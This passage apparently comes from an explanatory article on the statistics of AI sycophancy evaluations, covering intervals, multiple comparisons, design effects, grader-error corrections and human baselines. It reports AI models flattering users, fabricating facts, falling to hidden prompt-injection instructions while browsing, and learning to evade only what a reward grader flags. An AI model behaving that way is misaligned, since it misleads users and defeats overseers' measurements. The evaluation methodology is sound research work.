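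Miller also calculates that a typical paired test needs about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power, and suggests at least 1,000 questions for new tests. The calculation assumes a correlation of 0.5 and scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a sycophancy test, the number needed can be much lower or higher, depending on how common the trait is and how small a change the developer wants to detect.

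### Why the usual interval fails on small tests

Miller's formulas rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, where it usually makes the error bars too short.

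They tested it on simulated results, where they knew the correct answer. They drew 100 true success rates at random from between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated this set of 80,000 simulated tests five times and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, so it missed in 7.5% of cases instead of 5%.

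That is an average over all possible rates, and the problem is worse for uncommon traits. If a model's true sycophancy rate is 5% and the developer uses 100 prompts, the interval contains the true rate only about 88% of the time. When it misses, it is nearly always too low. If only one or two replies in the test happen to be sycophantic, the measured rate is low and the interval is short, so the model looks better and the result looks more certain than they really are.

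For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval is

(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

with z = 1.96 for 95%. For 5 sycophantic replies in 100, it runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, while the usual interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%. The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely and updates it with the results. Both did well in the simulations, even with few questions. An older method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, is safe but tends to be wider than necessary. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same results, did about as badly as the usual formula.

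To compare two models on a small test, they recommend Bayesian intervals for the difference, preferably a version that accounts for pairing. This approach also gives the probability that one model is really better than the other, which many readers will find easier to use than a significance test.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrapping on small tests, but finds that the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues performs worse above about 125 items. No single method seems best at every size. Arawjo's software, evalstats, selects a method based on the amount and type of data, and does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items.

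The small-sample problem hardly affects the main GPT-5 comparison. With 200 prompts per model, the usual interval for the difference between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main runs from 0.035 to 0.151. Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 0.035 to 0.153. The choice of method matters more when a result is close to the threshold for statistical significance, or when a test finds only a few cases.

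### When a test finds no cases

The usual formula fails when a test finds no cases. With p = 0, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the developer had proved that the behavior never happens.

A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result too surprising. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no cases in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper limit:

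upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n)

For 520 prompts, the limit is 0.57%, or about one reply in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts, a shortcut called the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer. For a clean result on 100 prompts, the limit is about 3%. Readers could calculate the limit for Opus 4.7's clean result in AISI's sabotage test if they knew the number of attempts.

A result with no failures can still be useful. Kaur distinguishes showing that one model's rate is low from showing that two models differ. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of answering 299 prompts without a failure, so no failures on that many prompts is decent evidence that the rate is below 1%. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes more than 15 times as many prompts per model. A result with no failures is much weaker evidence when the behavior is rarer, since a model that fails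 once in 1,000 replies has a 59% chance of showing no failures on 520 prompts.

### Comparing dozens of traits at once

Suppose an audit like Anthropic's compares two models on 40 traits, none of which has really changed. At the 5% significance level, the comparisons will show an average of 40 × 0.05 = 2 false differences, one of which will typically look like an improvement. If the traits are independent, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Comparing the new model with two earlier ones doubles the expected number to 4.

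Character traits are rarely independent. A model that becomes colder may score lower on warmth, sycophancy and humor at once. The expected number of false differences is still 2, but they tend to occur together, so one audit might have none and the next five. Differences on several related traits are therefore weaker evidence of a real change than differences on the same number of unrelated traits.

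The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 40 traits, a difference counts only if chance would produce one at least that large no more than 0.125% of the time. This keeps the risk of any false difference to at most 5%, but it requires about twice as many prompts for the same power. The main GPT-5 comparison would need about 330 per model instead of 160.

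The number of observations needed to detect a given difference keeps growing with the number of comparisons. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, comparing all pairs among 37 models means 666 comparisons. With 100 observations, the smallest difference the study could detect was 0.28 standard deviations in a single comparison, but 0.48 after a similar correction for the number of comparisons. Detecting a difference of 0.28 after the correction would take nearly three times as many observations.

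A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of announced differences that are false. Suppose 10 of the 40 traits have really changed, and each trait is tested at a 5% threshold with 80% power to detect a real change. On average, the tests will find 8 of the 10 changes and 1.5 false differences among the other 30 traits, so about 16% of the announced differences will be false. If only 2 traits have changed, the same tests will find an average of 1.6 real differences and 1.9 false ones, so more than half of the announced differences will be false.

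The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control this rate, ranks the differences from smallest p-value to largest. A p-value is the probability of measuring a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were really the same. To hold the false discovery rate at 5% among 40 traits, the procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 40, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05 ÷ 40, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and accepts that difference and every difference with a smaller p-value.

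In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied systems in which one AI model searches for patterns in another's behavior. Without a correction, the methods had false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95. A related correction that remains valid when the behaviors are correlated brought the rate down to around the target of 0.1, but the methods then found 36% fewer real patterns on average for the same number of queries. These rates shouldn't be applied directly to system cards, because an open-ended search like this is more prone to false findings than an audit with a fixed list of metrics.

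A published list of findings can include many that are individually uncertain. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases that language models don't mention in their reasoning, detected 52 biases with an average size of 3.4 percentage points. The final stage of testing used between 766 and 2,500 pairs of inputs, far more than many sycophancy tests use, but only 35 of the 52 biases had a 95% interval that excluded zero.

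How many traits a developer measured also affects how to interpret its summary. Chance alone would rarely produce significant improvements on most of a group of metrics, such as those Anthropic reports for honesty in Opus 4.8. A claim about one trait is much weaker if the developer picked that trait from 40 after seeing the results. If the developer had named sycophancy beforehand as the trait it expected to change, it could fairly judge that result at the usual 5% level, however many other traits it measured.

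## Related prompts, repeated runs and errors of the grading model

The calculations so far assume that the prompts are independent and that the grading model is always right. If the prompts resemble each other, the usual confidence interval is too narrow. If the grading model makes consistent mistakes, the interval may have the right width but be centered on the wrong value. Repeating the test reveals only some of these problems.

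### Five sources of variation

A reported sycophancy rate could have come out differently for several reasons. The developer could have picked other prompts, or the tested model could have given different answers to the same prompts. In an audit, the investigator model that plays the user could have taken the conversation in another direction. The grading model could have graded the same transcript differently. Training the tested model again with the same recipe would also have produced a slightly different model.

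*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's answers. Rerunning a test on the same prompts, however many times, measures only prediction noise. That is enough for readers who care about those exact prompts, but most also want to know how the model behaves on other messages.

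An ordinary confidence interval, calculated from one answer per prompt, covers both the variation between prompts and the randomness in the model's answers. The randomness in each answer affects its score, so it is already part of the spread used to calculate the interval. The same is true of randomness in the investigator's and grader's behavior. The interval doesn't cover errors that stay the same throughout the test, such as those of a grader that is always too lenient.

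| Source of variation | Does an ordinary interval cover it? | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Yes, if the prompts are independent | Write new prompts of the same kind |
| Randomness of the answers | Yes | Run the same prompts again |
| Simulated user or investigator | Chance yes, choice of investigator no | Run the same scenarios again, then change the investigator |
| Grading model | Chance yes, consistent errors no | Grade the same replies again, then compare with people |
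| Training run | No | Train the model again |

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of Petri-style audits, reports that the context given to an investigator model can affect what it draws out of the model being tested. In the Opus 4.8 audit, Anthropic gave the investigators a large fixed library with background on AI safety, recent news and the company's own use of Claude. A different library might have produced different scores, and repeating the audit with the same library wouldn't reveal that difference.

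### How much results change between runs

The system cards for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 don't report repeated runs of a sycophancy test, but some papers do. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) measured how often a model gave in when a panel of three other AI models backed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. It ran the test three times on 400 questions, choosing the wrong answers afresh each time. The model gave in on 75.75%, 78.00% and 79.50% of the questions, a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

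That spread hardly matters in the study, which compares conditions 15 to 30 points apart, but it would matter a great deal when comparing two models that differ by 2 points. Three runs are also too few to measure the spread well. If the results follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is about 1 to 12 points.

Results from personality tests are similar. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) repeatedly gave models the same questionnaires and found that most answered very consistently. GPT-5.4 was among the steadiest, while Kimi-K2 was less consistent but still fairly reliable. A developer therefore can't assume that run-to-run variance measured on one model applies to the next. Answers also differed more between Chinese and English than between repeats in the same language.

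*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports two measures of uncertainty for each shift in a model's political answers between languages. An interval from resampling the questions shows how much the result depends on which questions the test contains. A standard deviation over four runs shows how much the model's answers vary from run to run. Readers can then see whether a doubtful result needs more questions or more runs.

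Repeated runs can also show how much of the variation in a score comes from the answers and how much from the grading. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three sets of answers from each model and graded each set three times. New answers changed the score 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as regrading old ones, so extra money was better spent on collecting more answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found much less stable grading. When a grading model repeatedly scored the same items, 44.7% of the variance in its scores came from scoring the same question inconsistently, and the rest came from differences between questions.

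The office benchmark checks specific assertions and takes the majority verdict of three graders, whereas the other study looks at single scores. Sycophancy grading is probably closer to the second, since a grader has to decide how much praise is too much. With as much inconsistency as that study found, a single grade is weak evidence about a reply. Over many prompts, the inconsistency widens the confidence interval by only about a third, and an interval calculated from the actual scores already includes this widening.

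According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), researchers need to repeat a test even if they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Small rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates can still change the answers. Miller also warns that a lower temperature can shift the average score. Suppose a model at its normal temperature has a 10% chance of flattering the user on every prompt. If it always gave its most likely reply instead, it might score 0%.

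### Training the same model again

A random seed determines details of training such as the order of the examples. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models with three seeds each and scored their agreement with Democratic positions. The typical standard deviation of these scores across seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and training method.

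If OpenAI's sycophancy scores varied by 0.012 between training runs, two runs of the same recipe would typically differ by more than the 0.012 gap between gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. If they varied by 0.076, even the 0.093 gap between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main could come from variation between runs. But political agreement is a different trait, and OpenAI's training may be much more stable.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model, changing only the random seed, and tested it on a fixed benchmark. The variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance, which is all that error bars usually cover. An error bar covering both would be about 1.7 times as long. Such comparisons are rare because, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out, training large models several times is expensive. Developers are unlikely to train a flagship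 model twice only to estimate the uncertainty in its sycophancy rate.

Variation between training runs matters for some claims but not others. It is irrelevant to "gpt-5-main is less sycophantic than GPT-4o", which compares two finished models that people actually use. It does matter for "Our new training reduces sycophancy", because that is a claim about a method, and one trained model is only one sample of what the method produces. OpenAI writes that it trained the GPT-5 models to be less sycophantic and then reports their lower scores, which invites readers to credit the training. Both gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking scored well below GPT-4o, which gives the claim about the method some support.

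### The design effect

Test developers often write several versions of one prompt or run several conversations from one brief. Results within such a group tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items per group, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between items in the same group. ρ is 0 when items in a group are no more alike than any others, and 1 when they always agree. The effective sample size is the sample size divided by the design effect, and the corrected interval width is the original width multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

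In the Opus 4.8 card's test of Claude's constitution, for example, Anthropic picked 40 areas of the constitution and had an investigator model hold about 25 conversations on each, roughly 1,000 in all. A grading model scored every conversation from −3 to +3. With m = 25 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 1,000 conversations therefore carry as much information as about 294 independent ones, and the intervals should be about 1.8 times as wide as they would be if all 1,000 were independent.

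| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Interval widens by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 676 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 294 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 8.2 | 122 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 5 |

Anthropic doesn't publish ρ, but it notes that conversations on the same area start from the same instructions and diverge quickly, which suggests a low value. Miller measured how much grouping widened the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores on three public tests. It widened them by a factor of 1.10 for a reading test with about three questions per passage, 1.88 for math problems translated into ten languages, and 3.05 for a reading test with about 16 questions per passage. By the formula, these factors imply a ρ of roughly 0.09, 0.28 and 0.54. Assuming 0.1 is therefore not extreme, although ρ may differ for conversations about a model's character.

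It is unclear whether Anthropic's intervals already account for the grouping. The caption gives "n ≈ 1,000 per model" and a 95% interval but doesn't explain how Anthropic calculated the interval. Miller, who wrote his paper at Anthropic, recommends adjusting for groups and reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions. The caption gives only the number of conversations, which is weak evidence that Anthropic made no adjustment.

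There is also a case for leaving the adjustment out. Anthropic chose the 40 areas because they seemed most relevant, not at random from a longer list. If its claim covers only those 40, the differences between areas aren't sampling error, and the correct interval could be slightly narrower than the unadjusted one. Readers who want to know how Claude would do in other situations need the wider, adjusted interval. Comparing two models on the same areas requires the ρ of the differences between their scores. This is probably lower, since an area that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other.

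The problem is smaller in the main behavioral audit, which runs each seed instruction with two investigators, so m = 2 and the design effect is at most 2. Ignoring the pairing would make the intervals too short by a factor of at most 1.4, unless many of the seeds are variants of one another. Kaur warns against counting each message in an adaptive attack as a separate trial, because every message depends on the ones before it. Anthropic avoids this mistake by averaging over investigations rather than over the dozens of conversations that one investigation may contain.

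A developer that already tests several wordings of each situation can calculate ρ without running anything new. *SyPS* (2026) proposes a score for how often a model's sycophancy labels differ between wordings of the same situation, averaged over all pairs of wordings. If D is that average and p is the overall sycophancy rate, then for yes-or-no labels, approximately:

ρ = 1 − D ÷ (2 × p × (1 − p))

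If the rate is 10% and the labels differ in 9% of pairs, ρ is 0.5. The formula works best when no wording is much more provocative than the others.

### Several replies to one prompt

Repeated replies to the same prompt also form a group, and the share of replies that are sycophantic can be quite different from the share of prompts with at least one sycophantic reply. If 5% of a model's replies are sycophantic and the developer samples five replies per prompt, the share of prompts could be anywhere from 5% (if the replies to each prompt are either all sycophantic or all not) to 23% (if the replies are independent).

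Kaur's example from the Claude 2 card has this ambiguity, because Anthropic counted flagged prompts (4 of 328) but not harmful responses. Readers can't calculate the exact rate per response, but they can put limits on it. About half of the five responses to one flagged prompt were harmful, which means two or three. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the other three flagged prompts had one to five each, for a total of 5 to 18 harmful responses out of 1,640, or 0.3% to 1.1%.

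Publishing both rates, as Anthropic's newer card does, helps show whether attacks succeed evenly across environments. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 as a web-browsing assistant in 129 web environments containing attackers' hidden instructions, with ten attempts in each. With extended thinking and no added safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 62.8% of environments. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the second figure would have been about 98%, so the attacks evidently worked often in some environments and never in others.

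These two figures are enough to estimate ρ if the environments' success rates are assumed to follow a beta distribution, a common choice for rates that vary between groups. This gives a ρ of about 0.5 and a design effect of about 5.6. The 1,290 attempts then give about as much information as 230 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 31.5% is about 6 percentage points instead of 2.5. The estimate is rough because Anthropic counts only the attacks that the model saw. Readers could do the same calculation for sycophancy if system cards reported these two rates for it.

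Extra replies per prompt still help when good prompts are scarce. In an example with yes-or-no scores and prompts of evenly varying difficulty, Miller finds that four replies per prompt halve the variance, while no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. Adding new prompts reduces the variance more than adding the same number of replies to existing ones. In that example, five replies to each of 200 prompts give an estimate as precise as single replies to about 430 prompts, although the model has to write 1,000 replies. The developer should also average the replies to each prompt before calculating the confidence interval, since treating all 1,000 as independent would make it too narrow.

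### When graders disagree about the same replies

Graders can disagree widely. In one condition of *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a study of ways to reduce sycophancy, a DeepSeek model labeled 6.67% of replies as sycophantic, while GPT-4o-mini labeled 35.30% of the same replies as sycophantic. The difference seems to come largely from noncommittal replies, which one grader may accept because they don't endorse a false claim and another may label sycophantic because they don't refute it.

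Some of GPT-4o-mini's labels were clearly wrong. On factual questions, it marked 11.6% of answers as both correct and endorsing the misconception, and these contradictory cases made up 16% of its sycophancy labels on that task. However, the graders mostly agreed on how sycophancy rose and fell as the researchers adjusted the model. If the same grader scored two conditions, the difference between them can therefore be fairly reliable even when the sycophancy level reported for each is not.

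Graders did better in *Audit tools of the trade*, where three models scored 240 audit transcripts for sycophancy. Their agreement was 0.75, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on how realistic the same scenarios were was −0.04, no better than chance. The agreement on sycophancy is encouraging for tests such as Petri that average several graders, but graders can agree and still be wrong, for instance if they all overlook flattery in a dry tone.

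Only people can settle whether a grader's判断 matches human perception of sycophancy, but *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of flaws in a sycophancy benchmark, relays the complaint that researchers typically never check this. Human labels are also imperfect. When OpenAI examined disagreements between people and its factual-error grader for GPT-5, it found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people had missed.

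A single figure for agreement with people, such as the 75% that OpenAI reports for that grader, is also hard to use. If 5% of replies are sycophantic, a grader that never flags anything agrees with people 95% of the time. Readers need both the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of sycophantic replies it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of other replies it does not flag.

### Correcting a rate for the grader's mistakes

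The rate that a grader reports has two parts, the sycophantic replies it catches and the harmless replies it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for grading models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

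OpenAI doesn't publish the sensitivity or specificity of its sycophancy grader. If these were 0.80 and 0.97, and the published scores are shares of replies, the corrected rate for GPT-4o would be (0.145 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.149, close to the published 0.145. For gpt-5-main, it would be 0.029 instead of 0.052. The correction increases the fall in the rate from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main from 64% to 81%, so a grader that has the same error rates on both models can make an improvement look smaller than it is.

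Low rates are very sensitive to specificity, as the next table shows. It keeps the sensitivity at 0.80.

| Assumed specificity | GPT-4o (published 0.145) | gpt-5-main (0.052) | gpt-5-thinking (0.040) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.181 | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| 0.99 | 0.171 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| 0.97 | 0.149 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| 0.95 | 0.127 | 0.003 | Below zero |

At a specificity of 0.97, a model that never flattered anyone would still score 0.03, and about three quarters of the replies flagged for gpt-5-thinking would be false alarms. Sampling error aside, the negative result in the last row means the grader's specificity on those replies can't be 0.95.

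The developer has to estimate both figures from human-labeled replies, which adds uncertainty. If the grader correctly grades 97 of 100 harmless replies, the Wilson interval for its specificity runs from about 91.5% to 99%. The corrected rate for gpt-5-main could then be anywhere from 0% to 5.3%, even with an unlimited number of prompts. To correct a rate this low, people would have to label many hundreds of harmless replies.

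*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty in its results. The researchers used a model to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point. In a check against known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 matching pairs and 91 of 94 non-matching pairs. To calculate their intervals, the researchers resampled both the papers and the grader's error rates 10,000 times. They set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below the false-alarm rate of 3.2%.

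The correction fails when the grader is poor. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the grader flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the observed rate is zero, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the grader's sensitivity. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the result also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula divides by a number close to zero.

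### When the grader errs more on one model

Using one set of error rates for two models assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both. If it isn't, the measured rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. Suppose two models are each sycophantic in 5% of replies, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 on the old one. The measured rate will be 6.9%. If the grader's sensitivity is the same on the new model but its specificity is 0.99, perhaps because the new model's style is less effusive, the measured rate will be 5.0%. The developer could then announce a 28% reduction when the true rate hadn't changed, and testing more prompts would make this false result look more certain.

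OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares deceptive behavior in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking on ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI believes that removing the details may cause false positives in this category, possibly more for one model than for the other, and says it will investigate. Presumably, when a detail the user supplied is missing from the grader's input, the grader may label it as fabricated.

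Unequal false positives could easily produce such a rise, because small changes in specificity have a large effect on the reported rate of a rare behavior. If both models fabricated facts in 2% of replies and the grader caught 80% of these, a specificity of 0.99 for one model and 0.98 for the other would give reported rates of 2.6% and 3.6%. OpenAI offers this explanation but doesn't give the grader's error rate for either model. In his review of the card, Mowshowitz calls the explanation possible but argues that a developer has to assume the worst case until it has investigated a flaw in its test.

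OpenAI has better evidence that its method is biased in general. It had GPT-5.4 Thinking write new replies to its own past conversations, and the rates differed from those in the original conversations even though the model was the same. This check is useful for any trait, because if a test finds a difference between a model and itself, a similar difference between two models isn't reliable evidence that they differ.

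Developers have more reason to look for grading errors behind bad results than behind good ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on a test of hateful content, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI investigated and found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The correction seems fair, but a grader that makes such errors may also score another model too favorably, and developers have less reason to check for this when reported sycophancy falls.

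Grading models may also score their own output more leniently. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, found that grading models rated their own replies as less concerning than other graders did. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the constitution test in the Opus 4.8 card. Anthropic acknowledges that the grader's biases may have affected the scores, but doesn't think they explain much of Opus 4.8's strong results. Opus 4.7 was also one of the models compared, so leniency toward its own replies would have made Opus 4.8's lead over it look smaller.

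### A sycophancy score that served as a reward

Training can make a grader less accurate on the new model. A model trained with a sycophancy score as a reward, as OpenAI trained GPT-5, learns to avoid whatever the grader flags, including some real sycophancy. But it has no incentive to give up flattery that the grader misses, so that flattery will make up a larger share of its remaining sycophancy. The grader's sensitivity then falls for the new model but not for GPT-4o, unless OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on the same score.

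A grading model's sensitivity can depend heavily on how obvious a case is. According to the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI's monitor for misbehaving coding agents caught 97.6% of serious cases in a set of 21 transcripts, but 69% in a set of 63 borderline ones. A sycophancy grader would probably also be worse at detecting a subtle shift toward the user's opinion than obvious flattery.

The GPT-5 card does not make clear whether the same grader produced the published scores or whether OpenAI kept the test messages out of training. Suppose the grader was the same and the earlier assumptions hold, except that it catches only 40% of gpt-5-main's sycophantic replies while still catching 80% of GPT-4o's. The corrected rate for gpt-5-main is then 5.9% instead of 2.9%, and the fall from GPT-4o is 60% instead of 81%. The two models would have the same corrected rate only if the grader caught about 18% of gpt-5-main's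 sycophantic replies. That seems unlikely, so the training probably reduced sycophancy, though the size of the reduction is uncertain.

The similar fall in live traffic doesn't rule this problem out. If the same grader also judged the live replies, its systematic errors would affect both figures.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic says that none of its alignment tests use the tooling, prompts or detailed scenario designs from training. This assurance is clearer than OpenAI's, but it doesn't rule out that the same underlying model did the grading in both training and the tests. Anthropic also describes the graders in its constitution test as specific enough to serve as a direct training signal. If Anthropic starts training on them, later scores on that test will need the same caution.

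A developer can avoid the assumption of equal errors by having people label a random sample of each model's replies. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares one such method, PPI++, with the Rogan-Gladen correction. PPI++ starts from the human rate in the sample and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's rate on the whole test and its rate on the sample. If people find sycophancy in 6.0% of the sampled replies, and the grader finds it in 5.0% of the sample and 5.2% of the whole test, the simplest form of PPI++ gives an estimate of 6.2%. The grader's consistent errors cancel out because they affect both of its rates.

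OpenAI wouldn't need a grading model to detect a difference as large as the one between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main. If people's verdicts were close to the published scores, about 160 replies from each model would usually be enough. A few people could read those 320 replies in a day or two, without knowing which model wrote each one.

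## Comparing the rate with what people do

The rate fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to 5.2% for gpt-5-main, but even if people confirmed every verdict of OpenAI's grader, we would need a human baseline to judge whether 5.2% is high. If friends would flatter the writers of the same messages in 2% of their replies, gpt-5-main does it more than twice as often as a friend would. If friends would do it in 15%, even GPT-4o was about as frank as a friend. The rate would probably be different for teachers or doctors.

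Developers can have people answer the same prompts as the model, which gives a human rate to compare with the model's. They can also have people judge the model's answers, which shows whether the grading model counts what people would call sycophancy. Developers need both, because even if a panel confirms all 52 flagged replies in 1,000, they still don't know how often people would flatter in response to the same prompts. And if nobody has checked the grading model, the human rate may be as wrong as the model's.

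Comparing two models' rates doesn't require a human rate, because subtracting the same number from both leaves the difference between them unchanged. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reuses prompts from ELEPHANT, the personal-advice benchmark, to compare each model's replies in its chat product with its replies through the developer interface. It calculates proportions of replies without subtracting a human rate, which is enough for that comparison. A human rate is still needed to show from one of those proportions that a model flatters too much.

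### ELEPHANT's human answers

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, put 3,027 open-ended requests for advice to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each request came with an answer that a person had already written. GPT-4o graded people's and models' answers alike, giving a yes or no for each of three habits. Validation means reassuring the user emotionally, indirectness means hedging instead of giving clear guidance, and framing means accepting the assumptions in the question. A model's score for each habit is

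score = average over all prompts of (model's label − person's label)

where a label is 1 if the answer shows the habit and 0 if it doesn't. A model that scores 0 shows the habit as often as people do. The 95% margin of error is below 4 percentage points for every score.

| Share of answers showing the habit | People | Average of 11 models | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 22% | 72% | 78% | 66% |
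| Indirectness | 21% | 84% | 99% | 53% |
| Framing | 60% | 88% | 94% | 82% |

The last two columns add each model's score to the human rate. People accepted the asker's framing 60% of the time, so a model with the same rate would look very bad in a table without the first column.

A human rate also allows a more informative measure of progress, the share of the excess over people that a new model has removed:

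share removed = (old rate − new rate) ÷ (old rate − human rate)

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the fall is 21% for validation, 59% for indirectness and 35% for framing. On another set of prompts, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on framing, at 41 points above people compared with 34. These results show that a model can improve a good deal and still be far more validating than people are. They don't refute the 64% fall in the GPT-5 card, because OpenAI used different prompts and a later GPT-4o than the November 2024 version in ELEPHANT.

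The people in this comparison are an unusual group, though. Of the 3,027 human answers, 2,988 came from three advice forums on Reddit and 39 from ten professional columnists, according to a preprint that uses the same requests (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The Reddit answers are the top-voted or best-rated ones. Onlookers did much of that voting, and they may reward bluntness or wit more than the person asking would. The 22% is therefore the validation rate of strangers' top-rated comments, and the rate among friends would probably be higher. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the benchmark paper, acknowledges that strangers' advice may not represent advice in close relationships.

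Two other ELEPHANT results have no measured human rate to compare with. ELEPHANT had no human answers to its 3,777 statements containing doubtful assumptions, so it used 50% as the baseline. Models left the assumption unchallenged in 86% of cases, which is 36 points above that baseline but would be 86 points above a baseline of zero. In the other test, GPT-4o rewrote accounts of 1,591 conflicts from the wrongdoer's side, and models told both parties that they were not in the wrong 48% of the time. ELEPHANT assumes that people would back only one side. Researchers could test this by showing the two versions to different people and counting how often both narrators win sympathy.

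### How often people endorse the same actions

The best-known comparison with people appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2026. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models on the same requests for advice, and measured how often an answer endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

action endorsement rate = endorsing answers ÷ (endorsing answers + disapproving answers)

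The human rate was 39%, and the average gap on these requests was 48 percentage points, so the models endorsed users' actions about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people. The article's chart shows differences from the 39% baseline, which The Decoder gives in percentage points, from 38 for Mistral-7B to 55 for a Llama model. The abstract reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which could be misread as a relative increase that would put the models at about 58%.

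The main text gives no confidence interval for this gap, but readers can estimate one. The median model had 885 answers that took a clear side. If the human rate is based on about as many, the gap is 48 points, give or take about 4, so sampling error is small relative to the gap.

Leaving unclear answers out of the denominator matters more. The typical model gave clear answers to 885 of 3,027 requests, so it took no clear side about 70% of the time, and explicit endorsements made up about a quarter of all its answers. If people take sides more often than models do, the gap in explicit endorsements among all answers could be much smaller than 48 points. The researchers excluded the unclear answers because human annotators couldn't reliably tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. They report in the preprint that models still endorsed far more often than people did when those answers were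 included or classified differently.

The study also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases, against a human baseline of 0%. The baseline is 0% because the researchers chose only posts where the community had ruled against the poster. A fresh group of people would presumably side with some of the posters. The researchers report that their findings also hold when they use online crowdworkers' judgments as the baseline.

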